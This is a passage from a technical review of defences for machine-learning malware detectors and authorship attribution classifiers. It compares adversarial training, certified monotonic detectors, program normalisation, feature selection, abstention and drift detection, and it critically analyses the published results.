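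It is also hard to tell how many people the false header misled, or for how long. Kaspersky mentions that within weeks of the attack, the Washington Post cited two anonymous US officials who blamed Russian military spies. The indictment came 32 months after the attack. American intelligence agencies may have identified the attackers early, while researchers without access to secret evidence were still arguing about the code.

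### Gaps in the public record

These cases cannot show how often deception succeeds, because an attribution based on an unrecognised false clue is recorded as correct. If the header had not contradicted the code, Olympic Destroyer might have been labelled "Lazarus" in malware datasets.

Published cases are also a selective sample. Cisco Talos warns that organisations with the best evidence, such as intercepted communications, may be the least willing to share it. Gray and colleagues compiled a list of ten prominent hacking groups from public sources, and none was alleged to be sponsored by a Western government. They suspect that these sources, mainly American companies, are biased.

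The forgers' intended target is also uncertain. An automated system produced the false match, but Kaspersky thought the attackers were counting on a human researcher to find the header and use it. The indictment alleges that one officer worked separately on obscuring features of the malware to hinder investigators and get past antivirus software, which would be evidence of an attempt to evade malware detection. None of these reports documents an attacker altering malware to fool a machine-learning classifier of authorship or family.

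## Tests of training on altered programs

Researchers have also tried to build classifiers that resist evasion and imitation. A common method is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from deliberately altered examples as well as ordinary ones. Most tests of this method on programs concern malware detection, but one concerns hacking groups and another concerns the authorship of source code.

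### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier to make few mistakes on the training files as they are. Adversarial training adjusts it to make few mistakes on the worst versions of those files that an attacker could produce:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{z' \in A(z)} L(\theta, z', y)\right]$$

Here $z$ is a program, $y$ is its true label, and $D$ is the population both come from. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$, which researchers estimate from the training files. The classifier's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and $A(z)$ is the set of allowed versions of $z$, including $z$ itself. The loss $L$ is high when the classifier does badly on the version $z'$. A common choice is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the true label.

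Suppose a classifier gives the correct group a probability of 90%, so its loss is 0.11. The inner step searches $A(z)$ for a version with a higher loss and finds one that lowers the probability to 10% and raises the loss to 2.3. The outer step then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on that version. This adjustment creates new weak points in the classifier, so training repeats both steps many times. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) was an early application of this formula to malware detection.

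The set $A(z)$ determines what the resulting robustness means. Let $R(A)$ be the share of programs that the classifier labels correctly in every version that $A$ allows. If a set $B$ contains everything in $A$ and more, then

$$R(B) \le R(A)$$

Robust accuracy against a narrow set of changes is an upper limit on robust accuracy against a wider set that includes them. Even for the narrow set, the measured accuracy is usually an upper limit, because the attack cannot try every altered version of a program.

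The size of a change matters less for programs than for images, so the defender must choose which kinds of change to train on. An attacker can look for a kind the defender left out.

### A classifier for 18 hacking groups

*RoMA* applies adversarial training to group attribution. The team started with MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes and needs no disassembler. They built a dataset called AMG18, which contains 6,360 Windows malware files from 18 groups, ranging from 102 files for APT30 to 1,428 for APT17. AMG18 extends *APTMalware*, an older collection of 12 groups, and analysts at a Chinese security company verified its labels.

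The team trained on 80% of the files and tested on the rest. They do not report removing near-duplicates, which made up almost half of the executables that Yin and colleagues checked for their own dataset. If AMG18 has a similar share of near-duplicates, the ordinary and robust accuracy figures both overstate accuracy on new malware.

The white-box attacker in these tests tries to get the file attributed to any wrong group. The main attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss, changing only bytes that should not affect what the program does. After 50 steps, the ordinary MalConv network's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 1.7%.

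Training on such an attack is slow because every step requires another pass through the network. *RoMA* takes only one step per file. To make up for this, it learns 50 patterns of change, called global perturbations, during training and applies one to each file before taking the step. This approach rests on the assumption that changes that work on one file often resemble those that work on others.

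*RoMA* also adds two consistency losses to the basic loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{AT} + 0.3\,L_{AC} + 0.3\,L_{AD}$$

The basic loss, $L_{AT}$, penalises wrong predictions on both ordinary and altered files. The adversarial contrastive loss, $L_{AC}$, trains the network to represent files from the same group, altered or not, by similar lists of numbers, and files from different groups by dissimilar ones. An altered file's representation should then be closer to those of its own group than to those of any other.

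The adversarial distribution loss, $L_{AD}$, compares the network's predictions for each file before and after alteration:

$$L_{AD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{G} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ij}^{\text{adv}}}$$

$N$ is the number of ordinary files in a training batch, $G$ is the number of groups, $p_{ij}$ is the predicted probability that file $i$ belongs to group $j$, and $p_{ij}^{\text{adv}}$ is the same probability for the file's altered version. The loss is zero if the predictions for both versions are identical, even if both are wrong. It is meant to make the predictions stable, while the basic loss makes them accurate.

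The team compared *RoMA* with seven other methods. Two use ordinary training, three use adversarial training developed for malware, and two are adapted from image recognition.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, 50 steps | Robust accuracy, 70 steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv (ordinary training) | 90.1% | 1.7% | 1.7% | Not reported |
| AvastNet (ordinary training) | 89.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% | Not reported |
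| FGSM-AT (one step) | 87.9% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 45 hours |
| PGD-2-AT (two steps) | 88.7% | 31.9% | 25.6% | 59 hours |
| PGD-4-AT (four steps) | 89.6% | 36.9% | 31.6% | 83 hours |
| FGSM-RS (from images) | 89.4% | 11.5% | 6.9% | 46 hours |
| NuAT (from images) | 89.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 50 hours |
| *RoMA* | 91.0% | 80.1% | 78.8% | 40 hours |

*RoMA* was more than twice as robust as the next-best method and took less than half as long to train. It beat MalConv in ordinary accuracy by only about 12 test files, so the safer conclusion is that its robustness did not reduce its accuracy. The often-quoted figure of "over 80%" applies only to the 50-step attack. Robust accuracy was still falling slowly at 70 steps, and a longer attack might lower it further.

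A second attack, Carlini and Wagner's C&W, left all six adversarially trained networks between 85% and 89% accurate. It was weaker than PGD against every network tested, including the two without a defence, so this result adds little.

The team also removed parts of *RoMA* to find out which ones mattered:

| Version | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.0% | 80.1% |
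| Without the distribution loss | 90.0% | 79.0% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 84.4% | 55.7% |
| Without either consistency loss | 83.6% | 51.1% |
| Without global perturbations | 90.7% | 14.2% |
| Without all three | 87.9% | 10.3% |

The global perturbations made the largest difference. The two consistency losses together raised robust accuracy by 29 points with these perturbations and by only 4 without them. The losses therefore seem to help mainly when the altered training files are hard enough. The distribution loss on its own made a difference of about 14 files, which could be chance.

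The attacker knew the defended network and searched for longer than the attacks used in training. This made the test demanding in one respect, but both attacks depend on the network's gradients. A network can resist such attacks because its gradients point the search in the wrong direction, even though changes that would fool it exist. A search that does not use gradients would help to rule this out, but the team reports none. They also did not test kinds of change that were absent from training, or imitation of a chosen group. *RoMA* cannot abstain, so it assigns every file to one of its 18 groups.

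### Attacks that the classifier has not seen

Research on malware detection offers better evidence about unfamiliar attacks. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) trained MalConv detectors on a collection of 278,316 Windows programs, about half of them malicious. They used three white-box attacks from earlier research, one that replaces instructions with equivalent ones, one that rearranges code, and one that only adds bytes that never run. They tested each detector on the same 100 malicious programs.

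They first tried training on random changes of the same kinds. Training on random rearrangements lowered the rearranging attack's success rate from 90% to 78%, whereas training on changes chosen to fool the detector lowered it to 13%. The researchers who attacked authorship classifiers with compiler settings had suggested training on a representative range of settings. This result suggests that such variety might help with unfamiliar builds but do much less against an attacker who searches for a weak point.

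A follow-up by Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024), *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, lists the most robust detector from each kind of training. The middle columns of this table give the attacks' success rates. The rearranging and adding attacks could enlarge the file by up to 5%, the highest limit tested. The last column gives the share of unaltered malware that each detector found when set to raise false alarms on 0.1% of benign files.

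| Changes used in training | Replacing instructions | Rearranging code | Adding bytes | Unaltered malware found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Replacing instructions | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Rearranging code | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% |
| Adding bytes | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% |
| All three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% |

Training on one attack gave some protection against the others, but often not much. When a detector was trained on programs with replaced instructions, that attack succeeded 7% of the time, but adding bytes succeeded 94% of the time. The detector would have looked robust if researchers had tested it only with the attack used in training. *RoMA* reports only that kind of test.

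In the 2023 study, the team also used other published changes to attack the detector trained on all three kinds of change. Its robust accuracy was 49%, compared with 23% for the original detector. The training helped against unfamiliar changes, but about half of the malware still evaded detection. Some of these changes occasionally broke the programs, which would have made the changes less useful to a real attacker.

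GreedyBlock, the method in the last row, trains on altered files that do not have to work as programs, which removes the step that takes the most computation. By the team's estimates, training took about 11 days of computation, compared with 173 days for all three attacks together. The detector was not trained on any of the three attacks, although the researchers designed its training examples to resemble two of them. The team chose it as the best of 375 versions based on results on the same 100 malicious programs, so its 17% worst case is probably somewhat optimistic.

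Every attack in the table had full access to the detector it targeted. The two attacks that change code could search for up to 200 rounds, compared with at most 10 during training. The tests therefore covered an attacker who knew the trained model, but not one who had invented a new attack for it.

### Source-code authorship

*RoPGen* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applied training on altered programs to source-code authorship. It trained two existing neural attribution systems on four collections of C, C++ and Java programs, with 40 to 204 authors each. Quiring and colleagues had already attacked one of these systems, DL-CAIS. *RoPGen* adds altered copies of programs to the training data, some imitating other authors' style and others with smaller changes, all labelled with their true author. It also updates smaller parts of the network separately during training, which is meant to stop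 the network from relying on a narrow set of features.

The team tested two types of black-box attack. The search attack, taken from Quiring and colleagues, uses the classifier's output to choose its changes, and the team limited it to three changes per program. The style attack, which the team developed, rewrites a program to resemble another author's work without querying the classifier. Across all systems, collections and attacks, the average success rate fell from 28% to 6% for imitation and from 65% to 24% for untargeted evasion.

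These averages hide a large difference between the two attacks. The following results are for DL-CAIS on C++ contest programs by 204 authors:

| Training | Search attack, untargeted | Style attack, untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88% | 95% |
| With search-attack examples only | 61% | 100% |
| With style-imitation copies only | 81% | 16% |
| *RoPGen* | 58% | 15% |

The two middle rows show results for attacks that were absent from training. Training on search-attack examples gave no protection against the style attack, and training on style-imitation copies gave little against the search attack. *RoPGen* trained on both, so its results are not evidence about unfamiliar attacks. Even with that training, the search attack succeeded more than half the time.

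The defence weakened further when the search attack could make five changes instead of three. The attack then evaded *RoPGen* 67% of the time and succeeded at imitation 38% of the time, close to its 39% imitation rate against the undefended system. Neither attack used knowledge of how the defence worked, so an attacker with that knowledge might have done better.

Training on altered programs raised DL-CAIS's ordinary accuracy by an average of 2.6 percentage points but lowered the other network's by an average of 6.5. On the C++ contest programs, the other network's accuracy fell from 85% to 68%, and its training time rose from about one minute to 98. Li and colleagues consider the longer training time acceptable because a classifier needs training only occasionally.

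### A guarantee for known changes

Adversarial training offers no proof that a better search would fail. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, looked for a guarantee instead. Many ways of altering a finished program can only add to it. If such changes can only raise the features, and the detector's score for malice never falls when a feature rises, then no number of additions will make malware look benign. With $z \preceq z'$ meaning that the attacker can turn $z$ into $z'$, and $h$ for the score, this is

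$$z \preceq z' \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(z) \le \varphi(z') \;\Rightarrow\; h(\varphi(z)) \le h(\varphi(z'))$$

A detector with this property is called monotonic. The researchers built two monotonic detectors on 40 hand-picked features, assuming that the attacker lacked the malware's source code. No attack they tested succeeded against either detector. But both detected malware poorly, with areas under the curve of 0.69 and 0.76, where 0.5 is chance.

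Their second design, ERDALT, learns suitable features from examples of altered malware. Suppose an attacker replaces one library function with an equivalent one. The count of the first function falls and that of the second rises, but their sum stays the same, so the detector can safely use the sum. ERDALT learns a set of weighted sums, $T$, such that $T(\delta) \ge 0$ for every known change $\delta$ to the features, and passes the results to a monotonic network. Because $T$ is linear, a chain of $n$ known changes cannot lower any of the sums:

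$$T(\varphi(z')) - T(\varphi(z)) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} T(\delta_i) \ge 0$$

This proves robustness only against changes the designers knew about during training. It also assumes that the changes can affect the features in only a finite number of ways, which are the same for every program. Pierazzi and colleagues had pointed out that the same addition can have different side effects in two programs, so this assumption will often be only roughly true. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT "empirically" robust rather than certified.

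They tested it with eight existing black-box attacks on 200 malware samples, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack:

| Detector | Area under the curve | Samples that resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.916 | 82% |
| Network with weighted sums only | 0.943 | 91% |
| Network with monotonicity only | 0.874 | 71.5% |
| ERDALT (both) | 0.930 | 96% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 0.855 | 100% |

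Both parts of ERDALT were necessary for the 96%, because monotonicity made the network less robust when it had to use the original features. A random forest with ordinary adversarial training was about as robust as ERDALT and had a higher area under the curve (0.976). Another random forest, which ignored every feature that a known change could lower, resisted all the attacks and scored 0.952. The researchers did not test the defence on any kind of attack left out of its training, and none of the attacks was designed specifically to defeat ERDALT.

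The monotonic approach is also hard to transfer to authorship. A detector needs protection in only one direction, because malware authors have no reason to make their programs look more malicious, but an authorship classifier needs it in both. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are lists of features from programs by different people, and that an attacker can raise any feature. Raising each feature to the larger of its two values turns both lists into the same list, $m$. The classifier can give $m$ only one label, so it will be wrong about one of the authors. A guarantee for authorship would need features that attackers cannot freely raise, or some other limit on what they can change.

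### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

An attacker can repeat the attack on a retrained classifier. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, measured how much this matters for malware detection. They attacked a random forest with an existing tool that learns from the forest's verdicts, added the files that evaded detection to the training data, and retrained. They did this once in one experiment, and in another they repeated it on each new forest, keeping all the earlier files in the training data, until the tool found almost no new files that evaded detection.

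| Malware family | Evasion before retraining | Evasion after one round | Evasion after repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 96% | 6% | 0% |
| Strab | 77% | 45% | 2% |
| DCRat | 96% | 90% | 0% |

One round of training on altered files was nearly enough for Mokes but did almost nothing for DCRat. Repeating the process worked for all three families within five rounds. Adversarial training of the kind used in *RoMA* already includes this repetition, because it produces new altered files as the network changes. Adding one batch of altered files to an existing training set does not give the same protection.

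The 0% figures come from only about 50 test files per family, so the true rate could be as high as 7%. Jurečková and colleagues also chose these families because the tool had worked well on them, and they used the same tool for training and testing. The attacker could adapt to each new detector but had no new kinds of change to try. The researchers conclude that the process exhausts the attacker's options, but this holds at most for the options in that tool.

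### From altered bytes to recompiled programs

*RoMA*'s robust accuracy is weak evidence about recompiled malware, because its altered files all derive from the same compiled code as the originals. The network may have learned to discount the bytes that the attack can change and to rely on the rest, which recompilation can change. By the inequality given earlier, also allowing recompilation can only lower the 80%, but the experiment did not measure by how much.

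Some of the changes Lucas and colleagues made are closer to recompilation, because they alter instructions. The rearranging attack still succeeded 80% of the time against a defence trained on added bytes alone. Even that attack starts from an existing build, whereas a compiler with different settings can restructure the whole program.

*RoPGen* covers rewritten source code, but its classifiers take source code as input, and compilation would remove some of the differences it trains on. A classifier of binaries would need altered examples made by rewriting source code and then compiling it.

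Defenders seldom have the source code of real malware, so its developers can make a wider set of changes than a defender can train on. Source code is available for leaked malware and contest programs, which researchers could use to train a classifier on some compilers, settings and rewrites and test it on others, including ones an attacker chose with knowledge of the classifier. None of the studies described here did this.

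## Tests of normalisation, feature selection and abstention

Adversarial training works best against the kinds of change included in the training. Three other defences do not require training on altered programs. Normalisation converts equivalent programs to a common form before classification. Feature selection leaves out properties that are easy to change or unrelated to style. Abstention allows a classifier to give no attribution.

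### Normalising source code

Suppose one programmer writes loops with the keyword `for` and another prefers `while`. An attacker can usually convert one kind into the other without affecting what the program does. If a normaliser $N$ converts every loop to the same kind, in the training files and in new ones, the classifier cannot learn this difference and the attacker gains nothing by changing it:

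$$N(z) = N(z') \;\Rightarrow\; f(N(z)) = f(N(z'))$$

This holds for any classifier $f$ and any method of searching for an attack. But the defender has to know which kinds of change are possible, because the guarantee covers only those the normaliser removes.

*Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) tested normalisation against the source-code attack by Quiring and colleagues. The team included Xiaozhu Meng and Somesh Jha, who had earlier attacked authorship classifiers of binaries. Finding one exact common form for all equivalent programs would take far too long, so their normaliser approximates it. It counts 16 properties of a program, such as the number of `for` loops, and keeps making changes that lower the total until no such change is left. Each change lowers the total by at least one, so the process must end.

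The attack can make 42 kinds of change, and the normaliser covers 35 of them. The team left out inlining because it can break larger projects. They also did not normalise function and variable names, since that could erase too much genuine evidence of authorship.

They used the same 1,632 contest programs by 204 people as Quiring and colleagues, and the same two classifiers, a random forest and a neural network. This table gives their accuracy:

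| Test programs | Forest, ordinary | Forest, normalised | Network, ordinary | Network, normalised | Network, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.4% | 76.1% | 88.4% | 78.7% | 76.7% |
| Attacked with the 35 covered changes | 13.2% | 72.3% | 21.1% | 73.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacked with all 42 changes | 0.8% | 70.2% | 0.9% | 71.5% | 25.1% |
| Attacked with the seven other changes, knowing the normaliser | 10.2% | 37.3% | 21.1% | 49.9% | 26.2% |

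Normalisation worked well against the changes it covered. An attack using those changes left accuracy only four or five percentage points lower than on unaltered programs, though a perfect normaliser would have left no gap. An attacker who knew about the normaliser and concentrated on what it missed was much more successful, but the normalised classifiers were still far more accurate than chance (about 0.5% with 204 authors).

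A later version, *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (2022), gives the same 37.3% and 49.9% but describes the attack as using all 42 changes. It also reports that an attacker who used only the 35 covered changes gained little from knowing the normaliser, with accuracy still at 70.5% and 71.2%.

Normalisation lowered accuracy on undisguised programs by 14 percentage points for the forest and 10 for the network, so it improves overall accuracy only if enough programs are disguised. Based on the results for the attack with all 42 changes, the threshold for the forest is about 17% of programs, or about 28% if the attackers know about the normaliser.

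Some of this loss is unavoidable. If an attacker can turn Anna's program into Ben's and Ben's into Anna's, no classifier can be right about both under attack, so normalising both programs to the same form loses no accuracy that a classifier could have kept. Wang and colleagues prove that, in principle, normalisation does not reduce robust accuracy if every change it covers can be reversed.

Abstention can work better than normalisation when changes to a program cannot be reversed. In one example, 2% of programs can be turned into either of two other kinds, but not back again. Those two kinds have different authors and each make up 49% of programs. A normaliser that merged all three kinds would limit accuracy to about 49%. A classifier that abstained on the 2% could classify the other 98% correctly, even under attack.

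The comparison with adversarial training favours normalisation. Producing altered source code is so slow that the team had to train the network on a weakened attack. Training still took more than 20 days, whereas normalising the data took under 12 hours. The trained network was about 60% accurate against the weakened attack but only 25% against the full one. A defender with more computing power might have got better results from adversarial training. All these results concern untargeted evasion, so they do not measure how well normalisation prevents imitation.

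### What carries over to binaries

The formula above also applies to binaries, but the normaliser does not, because it rewrites C++ source code. Compilation removes some of the same differences. For example, a `for` loop and an equivalent `while` loop often produce identical instructions. But compilation also adds differences that depend on the compiler and its settings. A normaliser for binaries would have to recognise two optimised versions of one function as equivalent, including after inlining. The team had thought inlining too risky to handle even in source code. The normaliser would also be affected by the disassembler's mistakes and would need unpacked files. Unpacking is a kind of normalisation, and it improved the family classifiers that Zhong and colleagues tested.

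The 2022 version includes an experiment on compiled Windows programs, though its task was malware detection. The features recorded which of 22,761 library functions each program used. The team identified nearly 2,000 groups of functions that do the same job and replaced each group with a single feature, which records whether the program uses any function in the group. Swapping one function for another in the same group therefore leaves the detector's features unchanged. Attackers can also add functions, so the team used adversarial training to defend against that.

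| Defence | Malware missed, unaltered | Malware missed, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 100% |
| Adversarial training on added functions | 6.4% | 89.9% |
| Adversarial training on added and swapped functions | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| Normalisation and adversarial training on added functions | 5.0% | 5.5% |

False alarms rose only slightly, from 10.0% without a defence to 11.9% with normalisation. This is good evidence that normalisation can work on features of binaries when the defender knows which functions are equivalent. However, the attacks only altered lists of features, and the team did not build programs to match them.

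Merging equivalent functions would probably reduce accuracy more in authorship attribution than in malware detection. A detector can work without distinguishing between equivalent functions, but a programmer's preference between them is the kind of habit that reveals an author. Meng and colleagues altered function calls most often when they attacked authorship classifiers. No published experiment seems to have measured how much merging would reduce the accuracy of an authorship classifier for binaries or increase its robustness.

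### Leaving out fragile features

Designers usually select features to make a classifier more accurate or faster, but this can make it less secure. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) cites several studies in which classifiers became easier to evade after feature selection, because an attacker needed fewer changes.

Research on malicious PDF documents suggests one reason. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) identified "conserved" features, which an attacker cannot remove without breaking the attack. A standard selection method, set to select the same number of features, included only three conserved features for two detectors and only one for a third detector. To include them all, it had to keep between 83 and 510 features, depending on the detector. The features that best separated the classes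 were mostly ones that an attacker could change.

A defender can instead choose features that are hard to change, as Gimenez and colleagues did when they picked 40 by hand. With a random forest that used these rather than the usual several thousand, every attack failed on 98.5% of the malware samples. Its ordinary performance was slightly lower than that of their adversarially trained forest, which used a standard feature set (an area under the curve of 0.946, against 0.976).

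Even so, Gimenez and colleagues do not think feature selection is enough by itself, because an attacker can alter almost every static feature at least partly by adding material to the file. Features that record proportions are especially easy to alter, since adding one thing lowers the share of everything else. A group that writes its own malware can also change the 40 features more easily because it has the source code.

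A feature that is hard to change may also be useless for attribution. The number of sections in a file, for example, is of little help in identifying who wrote the code. An authorship classifier needs features that are both hard to change and distinctive of the author. *On the Feasibility of Malware Authorship Attribution* criticised earlier systems for attributing binaries because they could not separate an author's style from what the program does.

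The best available measure of the lost accuracy comes from Ali and colleagues, whose classifier fell from 82% to 68% accuracy when they limited one disassembler to real code. They did not attack the restricted classifier, so we don't know whether it is harder to evade. It would probably resist edits to names and text better than the original classifier, but not changes to compiler settings.

### Ranked classifiers for hacking groups

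Williams and colleagues built a system that can abstain from attributing a file, which normalisation and feature selection alone do not allow. It has separate classifiers for each hacking group, and each predicts only whether a file belongs to its group. The system ranks the classifiers by their precision and recall in training and by their number of training files, then applies them in that order. It attributes the file to the group of the first classifier whose score passes its threshold, and abstains if none does.

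A simpler design would run all the classifiers and choose the one with the highest score. The researchers avoided this because scores from different classifiers are hard to compare. A badly trained classifier for a group with few samples might give high scores to almost everything and be chosen over a more reliable one.

They used the 12 groups in *APTMalware* and features based on each file's text strings. The broad version of the system passes files first through classifiers tuned for precision, then through others tuned to balance precision against recall. The strict version uses only the first set. They compared both with an ordinary classifier that always names a group. The middle columns of this table show roughly what happened to every 100 files from known groups. For the last column, they removed one group at a time from the training data and averaged the results.

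| System | Right | Wrong | No answer | Files from the removed group declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Broad version | 87 | 5 | 8 | 45% |
| Strict version | 78 | 1 | 21 | 88% |

The broad version made 52% fewer wrong attributions than the ordinary classifier and only 3% fewer correct ones. With about 720 test files, that is roughly 37 fewer wrong attributions and about 20 fewer correct ones. But it still attributed more than half of the files from groups absent from its training data to a known group. The strict version was much better at abstaining on those files and made 87% fewer wrong attributions overall, but it also made 14% fewer correct ones.

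The averages hide large differences between groups. When the researchers removed the Equation Group from training, the broad version declined none of its files and the strict version declined 99%. Both versions did poorly on the Gorgon Group, with the strict version declining only 53% of its files and attributing many of the others to APT28. Analysts suspect that the Gorgon Group is based in Pakistan and APT28 in Russia, so this mistake would point to the wrong country.

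### The base rate of unknown groups

In a harder test, the researchers added files from a second collection, trained the strict version on the 12 largest groups and tested it on files from 72. The other 60 groups supplied 87% of the test files. The system declined 94% of those, but the ones it did not decline still made up about 5% of all test files.

Of 1,000 such files, about 870 come from unknown groups, and the system wrongly attributes about 52 of these to known groups. The other 130 files come from known groups. Even if the system attributed all 130 correctly, only 130 of its 182 attributions, or 71%, would be right.

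In fact it gave an answer for 70% of the files from known groups and the right answer for 69%. If $s$ is the share of files from known groups, $r$ the share of those named correctly, $c$ the share of those given any name, and $a$ the share of unknown groups' files given a name, then

$$\text{share of attributions that are right} = \frac{s\,r}{s\,c + (1-s)\,a}$$

The test set contained 904 files from known groups and 5,615 from unknown ones. The system made about 970 attributions, of which about 624 (64%) were right. A classifier that always named a known group could have been right about at most 14% of all 6,519 files, so abstention helped greatly.

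The paper reports 92% precision and 95% selective accuracy for this test. Its abstract applies these figures to all the files that the system classified, and its introduction applies them to files from known groups. Neither reading explains the 95%. Among all the files given a name, 64% were right, and among those from known groups, nearly 99% were. The figure does fit if each correct refusal counts as a correct classification. The system declined about 5,278 files from unknown groups, which gives

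$$\frac{624 + 5{,}278}{970 + 5{,}278} \approx 94.5\%$$

Williams and colleagues do not spell out this rule, but the same calculation also reproduces the published figures for two tests with more groups in training:

| Groups in training | Test files from unknown groups | Those files declined | Published selective accuracy | Attributions that were right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 87% | 94% | 95% | 64% |
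| 20 | 42% | 92% | 95% | 91% |
| 25 | 27% | 94% | 96% | 94% |

Selective accuracy barely changes from row to row, but the share of correct attributions falls steeply as unknown groups become more common. An analyst who has just received a name from the system needs the figures in the last column.

The 92% precision is an average over groups, weighted by the number of test files in each. Such an average can stay high if most false attributions fall on a small group. Suppose one group has 90 files and another has 10, and the system attributes all 100 correctly but also wrongly attributes 50 other files to the small group. Precision is 100% for the large group and 17% for the small one, so the weighted average is 92%, but only 100 of the 150 attributions (67%) are correct. Something similar may have happened in this test, although the paper does not break down the wrong attributions by group.

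Nobody knows what share of the files in real investigations comes from groups missing from the training data, but it could easily be more than half, because hundreds of groups are known. Williams and colleagues do not report removing near-duplicates, so accuracy on new malware may be lower than the accuracy they report.

### Refusals and anonymity

None of these tests included malware that someone had deliberately altered to mislead the system. The files from unknown groups were difficult because the classifiers had not seen those groups, and nobody had chosen the files to resemble a known group's work. The system abstained on 94% of them, but this does not show whether it would abstain on imitations. It also relies on strings, which are easy to edit, so it may be vulnerable to deliberate changes.

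Abstention does change what an attacker has to achieve. Let $s_i$ be the score from group $i$'s classifier and $\tau_i$ its threshold. An altered file $x'$ gets no label if

$$s_i(x') < \tau_i \quad \text{for every group } i$$

A high threshold makes it harder for an attacker to frame a particular group, because the file's score for that group must exceed the threshold, but easier to stay anonymous, because the file only has to score below the threshold for every group. Weakening the evidence for the true group may be enough to stay anonymous, as in the confidence-loss attack that Gray and colleagues describe, since no other group has to outscore it.

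A stricter classifier therefore protects innocent parties better but identifies attackers less often. In the largest test, the strict version gave no name for 30% of the files from known groups, although nobody had disguised them for the experiment. Out of 1,000 files, the system would have left about 857 for analysts to handle. Analysts cannot tell from a refusal whether a file comes from a new group, contains too little evidence or has been altered. But a refusal avoids sending them after the wrong suspect, which is often the worse mistake.

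### Drift detectors under attack

Malware changes over time, so a classifier's training data becomes outdated. A drift detector looks for files that differ from this data, and its warnings can prompt the classifier to abstain or an analyst to inspect the file. Research on attacks against such systems is recent. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested two drift detectors alongside classifiers that separate malware from benign software in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and had to evade both the classifier and the detector.

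Against the classifiers alone, the attacks succeeded for 71% to 100% of the malware, and larger changes generally worked better. When the drift detector CADE was added, larger changes sometimes lowered the overall success rate, because CADE measures how far a file is from the centre of each known class and heavily altered files looked unlike anything in the training data.

The other detector, Transcendent, was less consistent. The version tested judged how typical a file was by the file's distance from the boundary between malware and benign software. A file can be far from that boundary without resembling any known program, so Transcendent could accept files that CADE would have flagged. On the Windows data, the attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the malware classifier's internal representation of files than when it used a separate model trained to keep the two classes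 apart.

The defence also depended on how many files people could check. In most tests, an altered file counted as caught only if it looked at least as unusual as the 500th most unusual file in a later month's data. Checking 500 files would have covered about 8% of that month's Windows programs or 12% of its Android apps. As in many such studies, the researchers altered feature values under limits meant to keep the malware working, but did not report building and running the altered programs.

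The results do not cover families or authors, but they are a reason not to treat a drift detector as an independent safeguard. An attacker might avoid a warning by making a file look typical of another group. Making it look typical of no group would set off the detector, but the attacker might still stay anonymous.
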